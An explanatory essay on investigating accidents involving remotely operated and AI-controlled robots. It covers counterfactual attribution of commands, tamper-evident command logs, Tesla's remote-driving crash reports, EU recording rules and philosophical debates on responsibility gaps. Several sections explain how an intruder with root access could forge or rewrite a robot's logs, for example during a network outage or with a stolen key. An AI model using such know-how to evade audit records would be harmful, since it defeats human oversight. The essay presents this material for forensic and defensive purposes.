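Companies that sell home robots use the word "autonomous" more loosely than robotaxi companies do. The product page for 1X's *NEO* says the robot "works autonomously by default". Owners can book remote sessions in which a "1X Expert" will "guide" it through chores it doesn't know. The page also describes the Expert as remotely supervising the robot, and says early buyers will get "foundational autonomy".

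At the robot's launch in October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) listed opening doors for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights as tasks the robot would do from the first day. It also listed folding laundry and tidying shelves, with an Expert available for any chore the robot hadn't learned.

The sessions are closer to teleoperation than to the remote assistance that "guide" and "supervise" suggest. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, explains that the Expert sees through the robot's cameras and controls its movements with a virtual-reality headset. In one of the first demonstrations for journalists, NEO, under a person's control, took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and almost fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X didn't hide the human control, but a viewer who saw only the robot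 might have credited its software with the folding or blamed it for the near fall.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first. The product page is less direct. Its phrase "autonomously by default" is compatible with his admission if "default" means what the robot does when nobody has booked a session, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the robot does most chores by itself.

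It is still uncertain how Experts and the software will divide the work in real homes. 1X took orders for more than 10,000 robots in five days. In April 2026 it announced full-scale production, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and internal home tests and customer shipments planned for later in the year (1X, 2026). The division should also shift as the robot learns. For example, an Expert might control the robot's movements when it folds laundry in March, and the software might control them by June.

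1X gives people in the room some way to tell who is in control. According to SMARTmania, an Expert can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and admitted them, and the lights around the robot's ears change colour while they are connected. The owner can also mark rooms as out of bounds. Lights like these would help the nurse in the care-home doorway, but they would be weaker evidence if an intruder had root access to the robot's computer, because that computer may also control the lights.

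Besides the Expert, owners can pilot 1X's NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. If the robot bumps into a grandmother in her kitchen, the person at the controls could be a 1X employee, her grandson abroad, or someone who has stolen his login.

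## Telling an operator's command from the robot's own choice

After a robot has hurt somebody, an investigator has to establish who sent which command, what the robot's software decided, and whether the movement would have happened without the command. The investigator answers the last question with a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if only the command had been different. If a care-home robot would have knocked a resident over even without a remote worker's command, the command made no difference to the fall.

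Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a program that automates the test for fleets of machines directed by AI. Every command carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages that prompted it, and a statement of its intended effect. After an accident, the program discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of commands whose removal would have prevented the harm, and replays the incident without them to check. The usual alternative is to have a language model read the log and identify the agent at fault. Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best such methods found the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

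### Where the simple test goes wrong

Suppose a nurse tells the robot to "clear some space around Mrs Jones", and it pulls away the chair Mrs Jones is about to sit on. The request was a cause, because the robot would otherwise have stayed where it was, but so was switching the robot on that morning. An investigator can learn more by replaying the software's decision many times with the same request. If the robot pulls the chair away in 2 of 100 replays, the software made a rare mistake. If it does so in 90, ordinary testing should have revealed the problem. The investigator can also try a more precise request to see whether the nurse's vagueness mattered.

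The simple test fails altogether when two causes are each sufficient. The worker might order a step forward at the moment when the balance controller needs the same step to keep the robot upright. Without either one, the robot would still have stepped, so the test clears both. Du and Chen avoid this by grading each cause:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

$X$ is the smallest set of commands that would have to change to prevent the harm, and $W$ is the set of other events the test has to hold fixed. In this example, both commands have to change and no other events need to be held fixed, so each command gets a grade of 1/2. A command gets 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the harm. The grades aren't shares of the blame and needn't add up to 1. For example, if the harm required two commands together, both get 1.

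A command can also arrive too late to affect the outcome. If an intruder orders the robot to walk forward after a failed knee joint has sent it toppling onto the resident, Du and Chen's program grades the command zero because the knee caused the injury, even if the intruder meant to hurt somebody.

When an operator failed to intervene, there is no command to remove, so the investigator has to add a stop command and ask whether it would have worked. An operator needs about 0.2 seconds to react, the fastest headset system described earlier takes 0.064 seconds to pass on a movement, and the G1 that Ding and colleagues tested took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to stand still after losing its link, so a stop takes roughly 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. The operator could have prevented the collision if the danger was visible for three seconds, but not if it was visible for half a second. The investigator also has to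 specify whose failures count, because otherwise the test would include any visitor who walked past the emergency button. Du and Chen consider a missing command only if somebody had a duty to send it.

A correct counterfactual can still implicate an innocent person. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs a machine to do damage only after a colleague sends a certain harmless command. The damage would not have happened without that command, so the colleague gets the full grade of 1. Their program therefore reports causal involvement separately from culpability, which requires a breach of duty.

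On a benchmark that Du and Chen built from public records of robot accidents, the program recovered the intended answer exactly and assigned no blame for genuine accidents. But its guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key and that all influence passes through the recorded messages. Many of the attacks described earlier break one of these assumptions. If an intruder uses the worker's stolen key, the program will attribute the intruder's commands to the worker.

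Replays have limits too. Du and Chen note that running several requests at once on a server can change the rounding in a model's calculations, so an exact replay needs the same model, the same settings and an otherwise idle machine. If the robot uses a cloud model that the investigator can't control, repeated replays give only a probability. No replay can show whether the resident would have leaned forward if the robot had stood still.

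### What to record

A command record is a log of which commands arrived, from whom, and what the robot's software then decided. To support a counterfactual test, it needs at least these fields:

| Field | What the robot stores | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Account, device and signature | Whose key authorised the command |
| Mode | Who held control, and when that changed | Whether a person or the software was steering |
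| Command | The exact command, its number, and whether the robot accepted it | What the sender asked for, and any failed attempts |
| Sensor state | Camera images, joint positions and forces | What the software could have detected |
| Model version | Fingerprints of the AI model, its settings and the safety software | Whether somebody changed the software, and what to replay |
| Software output | The movement the model chose, and any change by the safety filter | What the software decided |
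| Motor output | The torque requested and the movement measured | Whether a part failed |
| Clock | The time, and the difference from the operator's clock | The order of events |

The sender field needs more detail when an AI model reads signs or listens to speech. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) attaches a label to every piece of information that reaches the robot's planner. The eight labels include operator, trusted sensor, camera, audio and memory. A label shows where the information entered the system but not whether it is true. If a visitor's note made the care-home robot walk on, the instruction would be labelled "camera", so the investigator would know that it hadn't come through the worker's headset.

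Recording everything takes a lot of storage. A robot with 30 joints that stores three four-byte numbers for each joint 1,000 times a second produces 360 kilobytes a second, or about 31 gigabytes a day. A video stream of 5 megabits a second adds another 54 gigabytes a day. A practical recorder therefore overwrites old data, but it should keep the minutes around any fall, hard contact or emergency stop.

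### Protecting the record

A hash chain can reveal some of the edits that an intruder with root access makes to a log. The recorder calculates a fingerprint $h_i$ for each entry $r_i$ from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i)$$

$H$ is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the recorder joins the two pieces of data. If somebody changes entry 200 in a log of 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But the calculation uses no secret, so an intruder can change entry 200 and recalculate every fingerprint from there on. *Traceable World State* (2026) calls this type of robot log "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof" for this reason. To detect such a rewrite, somebody has to keep a trusted copy of a recent fingerprint elsewhere. If the robot sends one to an outside server every second, an intruder can rewrite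 at most the last second of the log without contradicting the server's copy.

A secret key can provide similar protection if the recorder keeps changing it. After each entry, the recorder calculates a new key from the old one, $K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 5,000 finds only the current key and can't use it to calculate the earlier ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this approach to the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Changing the key doesn't protect later entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explains that hash chains protect only what a system wrote before the break-in. After that, an intruder can write false entries with valid fingerprints.

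Hardware attestation helps establish whether there was a break-in. When the robot starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads and signs the list with a key that never leaves the chip. An outside server can compare the list with the fingerprints of the maker's official versions. The comparison would reveal a modified balance controller, but not necessarily an intruder who takes over an official program while it is running. The chip would also sign a false sensor reading if the main computer supplied one.

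An intruder with root access can therefore forge any sender, sensor reading, decision or time recorded only on the robot's computer. They can't forge the worker's digital signature, or change the headset's log, the Wi-Fi router's records, the care home's security video or fingerprints already sent off the robot. A separate recorder wired to the motors would be particularly useful, because it could show that the legs moved before the supposed command arrived.

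The outside copy also needs a keeper who isn't a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that users of cloud logging services have to trust the company that runs the log. A dishonest maker could even show the care home one version of the log and the insurer another. *NovaFabric* guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

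### Ten seconds in the care home

Here is an invented record of the fall in the care home. The worker's headset sends 50 numbered commands a second, and all times are from the robot's clock.

| Time | Source of control | Command or decision | What the sensors measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Worker's headset | No. 4,817: walk forward at 0.2 m/s | Resident 1.4 m ahead |
| 3.0 s | Worker's headset | No. 4,967: stand still | Resident 0.8 m ahead |
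| 4.0 s | Worker's headset | No. 5,017: reach out with the cup | Hand stops 0.3 m from the resident |
| 6.4 s | Worker's headset | No. 5,137: hold position | Robot standing still |
| 6.9 s | Robot's software | No command for 0.5 s, so end the session and resume "collect cups" | Robot standing still |
| 7.1 s | AI model | Walk forward at 0.4 m/s | Legs start to move |
| 7.9 s | AI model | Keep walking | Sudden force on the hand; resident falls |
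| 8.6 s | Stop button on the robot | Stop | Robot slows down |
| 9.3 s | Worker's headset | No. 5,282 arrives; robot refuses it because of the stop | Robot standing still |
| 10.0 s | None | Wait for a restart | Robot standing still |

The worker was steering until about a second before the fall, but the record shows that the AI model chose the step. The software had lost contact with the worker and gone back to an old task. The model's fingerprint matches the maker's official version, so there is no sign that anyone altered it.

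The worker pressed stop just before the robot began to walk, but the command was one of 144 that never reached the robot, so the robot's record doesn't contain it. That record alone might suggest that the worker failed to intervene. The headset's log contains the command, No. 5,168, with a time of 7.14 seconds. By comparing earlier messages in the two logs, the investigator finds that the headset's clock was 0.12 seconds ahead of the robot's, so the worker pressed stop at 7.02 seconds. Without this correction, the worker would seem to have reacted only after the robot moved.

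Next, the investigator replays the incident with one change at a time. If the robot stands still after losing its link, it doesn't touch the resident, so the rule that let it resume the old task was a cause of the fall. If the worker hadn't reached out with the cup, the robot wouldn't have hit the resident at 7.9 seconds either, because by then it had walked only 0.32 metres and the resident was 0.8 metres away. The worker's reach was therefore also a cause, although the worker did nothing wrong by reaching.

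The record can't show why the link failed. A weak signal and a jammer can leave the same gap, so the investigator would need records from the router or other nearby devices. If the robot sends its fingerprints over the same Wi-Fi, the failure also kept any from leaving the building between 6.4 and 9.3 seconds. During that time, an intruder with root access could have rewritten the most important entries without contradicting an outside copy. The headset's log would still confirm the worker's stop, but only a separate recorder could confirm what the motors did.

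### What an alarm proves

Suppose the home also has a detector that catches 90 per cent of false commands and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine ones. These invented rates are close to those of the detector that Alemzadeh and colleagues built for a surgical robot. If 1 command in 1,000 is false, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

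More than 99 per cent of the alarms are false because genuine commands far outnumber an intruder's. At 50 commands a second, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms in any ten seconds of ordinary work. If the worker's lawyer found one alarm just before the fall, it would be almost no evidence that an intruder was involved.

The same alarm can matter when there is other evidence. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a false command by $0.9 / 0.1 = 9$. If the robot had unpatched firmware and an unknown device had joined its network that afternoon, the investigator might already think there was a 1 in 5 chance that a particular command was false, which is odds of 1 to 4. The alarm would raise the odds to 9 to 4, a chance of about 69 per cent. This calculation assumes the alarm is independent of the other evidence, so fifty alarms about the same unusual movement shouldn't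 be counted as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need with an imaginary case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders around the room. Her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong.

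*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022), a later draft standard, specifies a recorder that receives data from the robot but can't send anything back, so it doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. It can store each motor's requested and actual positions, camera images, sound, text commands, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. It records the time from its own clock as well as the robot's. When it is full, it overwrites the oldest entries.

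Following the draft would not be enough to identify an intruder. It has a field for text commands but none for their sender, although a maker could add one. Apart from bookkeeping entries, it requires only the robot's time, and commands, decisions and sensor readings are optional. Each record has only a non-cryptographic checksum, which an intruder could recalculate after altering the record. These choices are reasonable for investigating honest mistakes and faults, and the draft would be easy to strengthen with signatures and copies stored elsewhere.

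Winfield, Webb and colleagues also practised an investigation in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), staging an accident in which a volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers played the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the recorder's data. An exercise like this can reveal missing data and confusing procedures, but it doesn't test whether an intruder could tamper with the recorder to hide something.

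The purpose of an investigation affects what people will tell it. Winfield and colleagues explain in their 2020 study that air accident investigators try to prevent the next accident, and that the law may bar others from using the evidence investigators collect to punish people or support claims. Staff can then be open about their mistakes. A care home that wants both honest witnesses and compensation for the resident may need two inquiries, which could share the robot's data but not the interviews.

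### Evidence left in the robot

Many robots have no such recorder, so investigators have to use whatever the software leaves behind. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* describes a tool that extracts evidence about ROS programs from a robot's working memory, which could reveal a malicious program that never wrote itself to disk. Working memory is usually lost when the power goes off, so an emergency stop that cuts power to the main computer may also destroy the evidence. A stop that cuts power only to the motors would preserve it.

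In another demonstration, described in *CAI* (2025), an AI agent examined the ROS system of a MiR-100, a wheeled industrial robot, and found evidence that somebody had disabled the zones in which the robot should stop for people. That evidence would matter a great deal after a collision, but it wouldn't be enough to identify who had disabled them. A technician who turned the zones off for a test and forgot to restore them could leave much the same traces as an attacker.

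### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

Among robots, cars have the most developed public crash records. The engineering body IEEE first published a standard for vehicle event recorders in 2004. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. These reports have a field for the type of driver or operator, but it hasn't reliably identified the person who was driving.

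By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes in which a remote worker was driving one of its robotaxis. Only one of those reports used the code for a remote operator, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Two more crashes followed in August, and both were reported with that code, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*.

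| Crash | What the remote worker hit | Speed | Coded as remote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | No |
| Austin, January 2026 | Construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| Houston, May 2026 | Tree stump | 2 mph | Yes |
| Dallas, August 2026 | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| Austin, August 2026 | Dumpster | 1 mph | Yes |

In both crashes without the remote code, a Tesla employee was also in the car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* has a separate code for a combination of in-vehicle and remote operators. Even the correct code wouldn't have shown who was driving, because NHTSA defines a remote operator as somebody *capable* of remote driving, fallback or assistance. A worker who only advised the car and one who steered it into a fence can therefore have the same code.

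In Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA, only the written narratives showed that a person was steering remotely. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep the narratives confidential, and the first two remotely driven crashes became public only when the company released the narratives in May 2026, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets companies claim confidentiality for just three items: the name of the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative.

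Tesla's disclosure helped the company in other respects. Electrek found that other drivers were at fault in most of Tesla's robotaxi crashes. Five crashes also don't show that remote driving is especially dangerous, because Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, and crash reports don't include takeovers that went well.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that all five reports also describe Tesla's automated system as "verified engaged". This label and the narratives seem to conflict, but they can both be correct because NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Even a failed attempt to switch it on counts. If the software was driving 20 seconds before a remote worker hit the fence, the system still counts as engaged, so the label doesn't show who hit the fence.

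The definition may also leave out some crashes, because the order requires a report only if the automated system was engaged within those 30 seconds. If a worker had been driving remotely for a minute, and the company regarded the software as disengaged during that time, it might not have to report the crash. A field giving the time of each change of control would fix both problems.

### Five seconds or thirty

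Tesla uses a shorter period in its own safety statistics, counting a crash against Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, only if the software was on at impact or in the five seconds before. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that dangerous behaviour by the software can force a driver to take over shortly before a collision (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026).

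The choice of period matters because a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 67 metres in five seconds and 400 metres in thirty. If the software steers into the wrong lane and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting something, NHTSA will require a report if the crash is serious enough, but Tesla's statistics will leave it out. The 30-second period also includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 25 seconds and made a mistake.

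NHTSA's period is better for finding crashes that deserve a closer look, which is its purpose, but both it and Tesla's are too crude to assign a cause. An investigator needs to know when control changed, what the software had done by then, and whether the driver still had time to avoid the collision. The investigator can't determine this from a fixed number of seconds. Similarly, the one-second gap between teleoperation and contact in the care home didn't make the worker responsible for the fall.

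The senators also warn that a severe collision may destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data, so the worst crashes may be missing from the company's statistics. They add that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes. Federal records were still redacted in November 2026, when Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from them. The records list the software as "engaged", which under NHTSA's definition doesn't establish that it was driving at the moment of impact.

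### What European law requires

The European Union's machinery regulation requires machines to collect evidence of both legitimate and illegitimate interventions in their software, and of changes to the configuration. Machines must also be able to identify their safety software at any time. The log of versions and interventions must remain available for five years after a new version of the safety software is uploaded.

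Another rule requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year.

These duties would help explain the care-home fall. The log of interventions should show whether somebody had changed the robot's safety software, and the record of safety decisions should show whether its safety filter classified the step as dangerous. But neither rule expressly requires the robot to record the worker's ordinary commands or who sent them. Neither expressly requires it to record the AI model's decision to resume collecting cups, unless the model is also part of a safety system. One year may also be too short if the family takes longer to bring a claim.

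The regulation says the five-year log and the one-year record exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets its safety requirements. It gives the resident's family no right to see them, although a court may be able to order disclosure under other laws.

The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to record events. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so Du and Chen's description of the duty as already in force is out of date. Under the same amendments, machinery with AI need only follow the rules for its own sector.

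The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The article, a critique of the change, gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why. The machinery regulation's own recording duties should cover part of that case if the forklift's AI falls under the rule for self-evolving machines. But the article is right that the AI Act's broader duties won't directly apply to the forklift.

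### Privacy and control of the evidence

A good command record also captures people's lives in detail. In a care home, it might contain video of residents undressing, conversations about their health, and every pause and mistake the remote worker makes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy as an open question for the ethical black box, along with what to record and for how long.

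The home can reduce the intrusion without losing the evidence it is most likely to need. The robot could overwrite ordinary video after an hour and keep it longer only after a fall, a hard contact or a complaint. It could encrypt the saved data so that opening it requires two keys, one held by the home and one by a residents' representative. Outside witnesses could store the fingerprints without seeing the video. The recorder should add a secret random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short entry, such as a resident's name and room number, and check the guess against the fingerprint.

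A maker that can't change fingerprinted evidence unnoticed can still withhold it. It may have the only copy of the data, the only program that can read the data, or the only copy of the AI model needed for a replay. A care home's purchase contract could require the maker to supply a readable copy of the command record within days of an injury and to deposit each version of the model with an independent body. That body could run the replays and report the results without handing over the model, which would protect the maker's legitimate interest in keeping its software from competitors.

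## Whether anyone is morally responsible

A good command record can show that a robot's software, rather than its remote worker, chose the step that knocked a resident over, but not whether anybody deserves blame. Causing a harm, deserving blame for it, owing the victim an explanation and owing compensation are different things, and in a single accident they may not all apply to the same party.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the driver still owes the parents an answer. He should explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, they could rightly blame him for that. Compensation might come from an insurer that had nothing to do with the accident.

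### The responsibility gap

Most of the philosophical dispute about AI concerns blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines will cause some harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone:

1. **Blame requires control and knowledge.** People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. **With an ordinary machine, somebody has both.** The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the maker is responsible.
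3. **The maker of a learning machine has too little of either.** The machine changes its behaviour after the sale, in response to people and places the maker never saw. The maker can test a neural network but can't read what it has learned.
4. **So does the operator.** The software chooses the movement, and it may act too fast, or on too much information, for a person to check.
5. **Some harms therefore have nobody to blame.**

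In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The maker didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility for the harm they cause.

The third step is weaker for a robot whose AI model stays fixed between updates. Its maker can't read the network either, but can test the same network in thousands of simulated rooms before selling the robot. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because a good average doesn't rule out an error. He is right about averages, but people can be careless without being certain of the result. If a maker knew that its robot struck somebody in 2 per cent of simulated handovers and sold it anyway, it could foresee an injury, though not which resident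 would be hurt. A robot that keeps learning in the home fits the argument better, because nobody tested the version that caused the harm.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked who should stand trial.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrongly. If the aircraft has also learned from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander took a risk by sending it, much as an officer does when firing artillery, but a shell doesn't choose its target. The more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Sparrow also rules out the machine, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. He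 compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be responsible themselves.

Unlike Matthias, Sparrow also needs the premise that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each killing. He accepts that individual accidents happen even in a just war, but concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

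The argument applies only partly to a care home. A home owes its residents at least as much respect as an army owes its enemies, but Sparrow is writing about machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. For machines with little autonomy, he holds that any responsibility lies with whoever put them in a position to do harm. A robot that hands out drinks is probably much closer to these simpler machines.

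### Deployment as a choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame for choosing to drink and drive. Critics of Matthias apply the same reasoning to people who release a machine they can't predict. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either no one is to blame for a harm, or designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accepts that unpredictable software makes it harder to link a harm to a particular person, but argues that regulators can still hold the organisation accountable.

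Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He grants that a company selling unpredictable lifts may be responsible if it doesn't warn people properly about the danger, but replies that no safer lift may be available and that modern life depends on such machines. This reply is convincing for a rover on Mars, where no human driver is available, but much less so for a robot bringing a cup of water, since a carer can do that.

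The objection doesn't cover every case. Suppose the maker tested the robot thoroughly, the home supervised it properly, and the expected benefits to residents clearly outweighed the risk. If the robot then hurts somebody and nobody could reasonably have prevented it, the choice to deploy it wasn't blameworthy.

### Harms without blame

Matthias describes a harm that doesn't trouble him, even though nobody is responsible for it. A technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Society treats this as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. It is hard to see why the same fall should threaten morality if the rover's own software chose the route. Matthias answers that such cases will become much more common. If so, that is a strong reason to make the machines safer, but it doesn't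 show that anybody has escaped blame they deserve.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and want to replace it with the idea of a control gap, a mismatch between the control a machine exercises and the moral control it ought to have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also calls the present concept defective and proposes splitting it into two, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

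Others still defend some version of a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) accepts one for AI agents because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control. But complete control is too high a standard, since lorry drivers don't have it either. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, takes a more plausible middle position, finding no gap in blame but gaps in accountability (roughly, the duty to explain) and in active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm).

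### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Kiener thinks AI makes too many people responsible rather than too few. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. In one of his examples, a car crashes after an engineer's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both the engineer and the owner are answerable to the victims.

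Responsibility isn't divided among the people involved, so adding more people doesn't reduce how much each must answer for. When the worker and the balance controller order the same step, Du and Chen's program gives each command a grade of 1/2, but Kiener would ask the worker and the maker each to answer in full.

Kiener concedes that his argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener's argument also leaves part of the gap open. Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves or if they are fair targets of resentment, and Kiener's careful engineer fits only the first description. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much attitudes such as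 resentment matter to responsibility.

Even if many people are responsible, that could also be little help to a family that gets only a partial answer from each of a dozen engineers, testers and managers. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is either this familiar problem of "many hands" or the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that one person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check" beforehand, accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. Without the requirement of high standing, a company could have its most junior worker sign. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether a person can become responsible just by saying so. A promise can create a duty to explain and to pay, but it is less clear that it can make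 somebody blameworthy. If a care-home manager accepts responsibility for a robot and an undetectable fault then injures a resident, her signature doesn't make her careless.

### The moral crumple zone

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants' judgements contradicted the idea that people who deploy autonomous AI escape responsibility. This is evidence of how people assign responsibility, but they may assign it unfairly.

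*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and wrongly shut off the emergency pumps. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand, and two of the three pilots had little experience of doing so. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.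 In both cases, the news coverage focused on human error.

Elish argues that these people received more of the blame than their control over the system justified, even if they made mistakes. The rules can encourage this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

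A crumple zone doesn't form in every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took the blame. Investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the public heard of the accidents. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's ordinary automatic braking was off. The driver may have been watching a video, but even a person who is at fault can take blame that belongs to others.

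A care home faces the same danger in the hours after a fall. In the hypothetical accident record, uncorrected clocks make it look as if the worker pressed stop too late. If the home announces the cause before somebody corrects the clocks, it will probably blame the wrong person.

### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may do no more than press a button whenever a light comes on. They turn the idea into two necessary conditions that a designer can work with.

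**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. A program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed this condition because it had learned to look for snow in the background. A care-home robot could fail similarly if it had learned to stop for occupied chairs rather than for people, and so kept walking when a resident stood up.

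The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It isn't enough for two people to each understand one half. For example, the maker's engineers may know that the robot resumes its old task after half a second without a signal, but consider its use the home's responsibility. If the home's manager accepts that responsibility without knowing about this rule, nobody meets the condition. Its purpose is partly preventive, since a manager who knew about the rule could have asked the maker to change it.

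Read literally, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control could count a hijacked robot as being under control. The robot may respond very well to the intruder's reasons, and the intruder may know exactly what it can do and how people will react. The intruder's bad goal wouldn't rule out control, because they allow that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving a bad goal, such as a commander's unlawful attack. They could reply that an intruder isn't one of the relevant people, but their definition of tracking doesn't specify who is. For robots, the definition also needs to require that whoever is in control is authorised to be.

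They say a general should consider several things before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with it or seize control of it. A care-home manager who doesn't know whether the robots have unpatched flaws lacks a similar part of the understanding that tracing requires.

### One worker and twenty robots

Suppose one remote worker watches 20 care-home robots, looking at each for three seconds in turn. A danger becomes visible three seconds before a collision. Stopping the robot can take 1.6 seconds, including the worker's reaction, so the worker has to see the danger within the first 1.4 seconds. If it appears at a random moment, the chance of this is

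$$\frac{3 + 1.4}{20 \times 3} \approx 7\%.$$

Even a worker who never looked away from the screens would miss about 93 per cent of such dangers. Yet because the worker's job is to supervise the robots, they are the obvious person to blame after an injury, which makes this arrangement a moral crumple zone.

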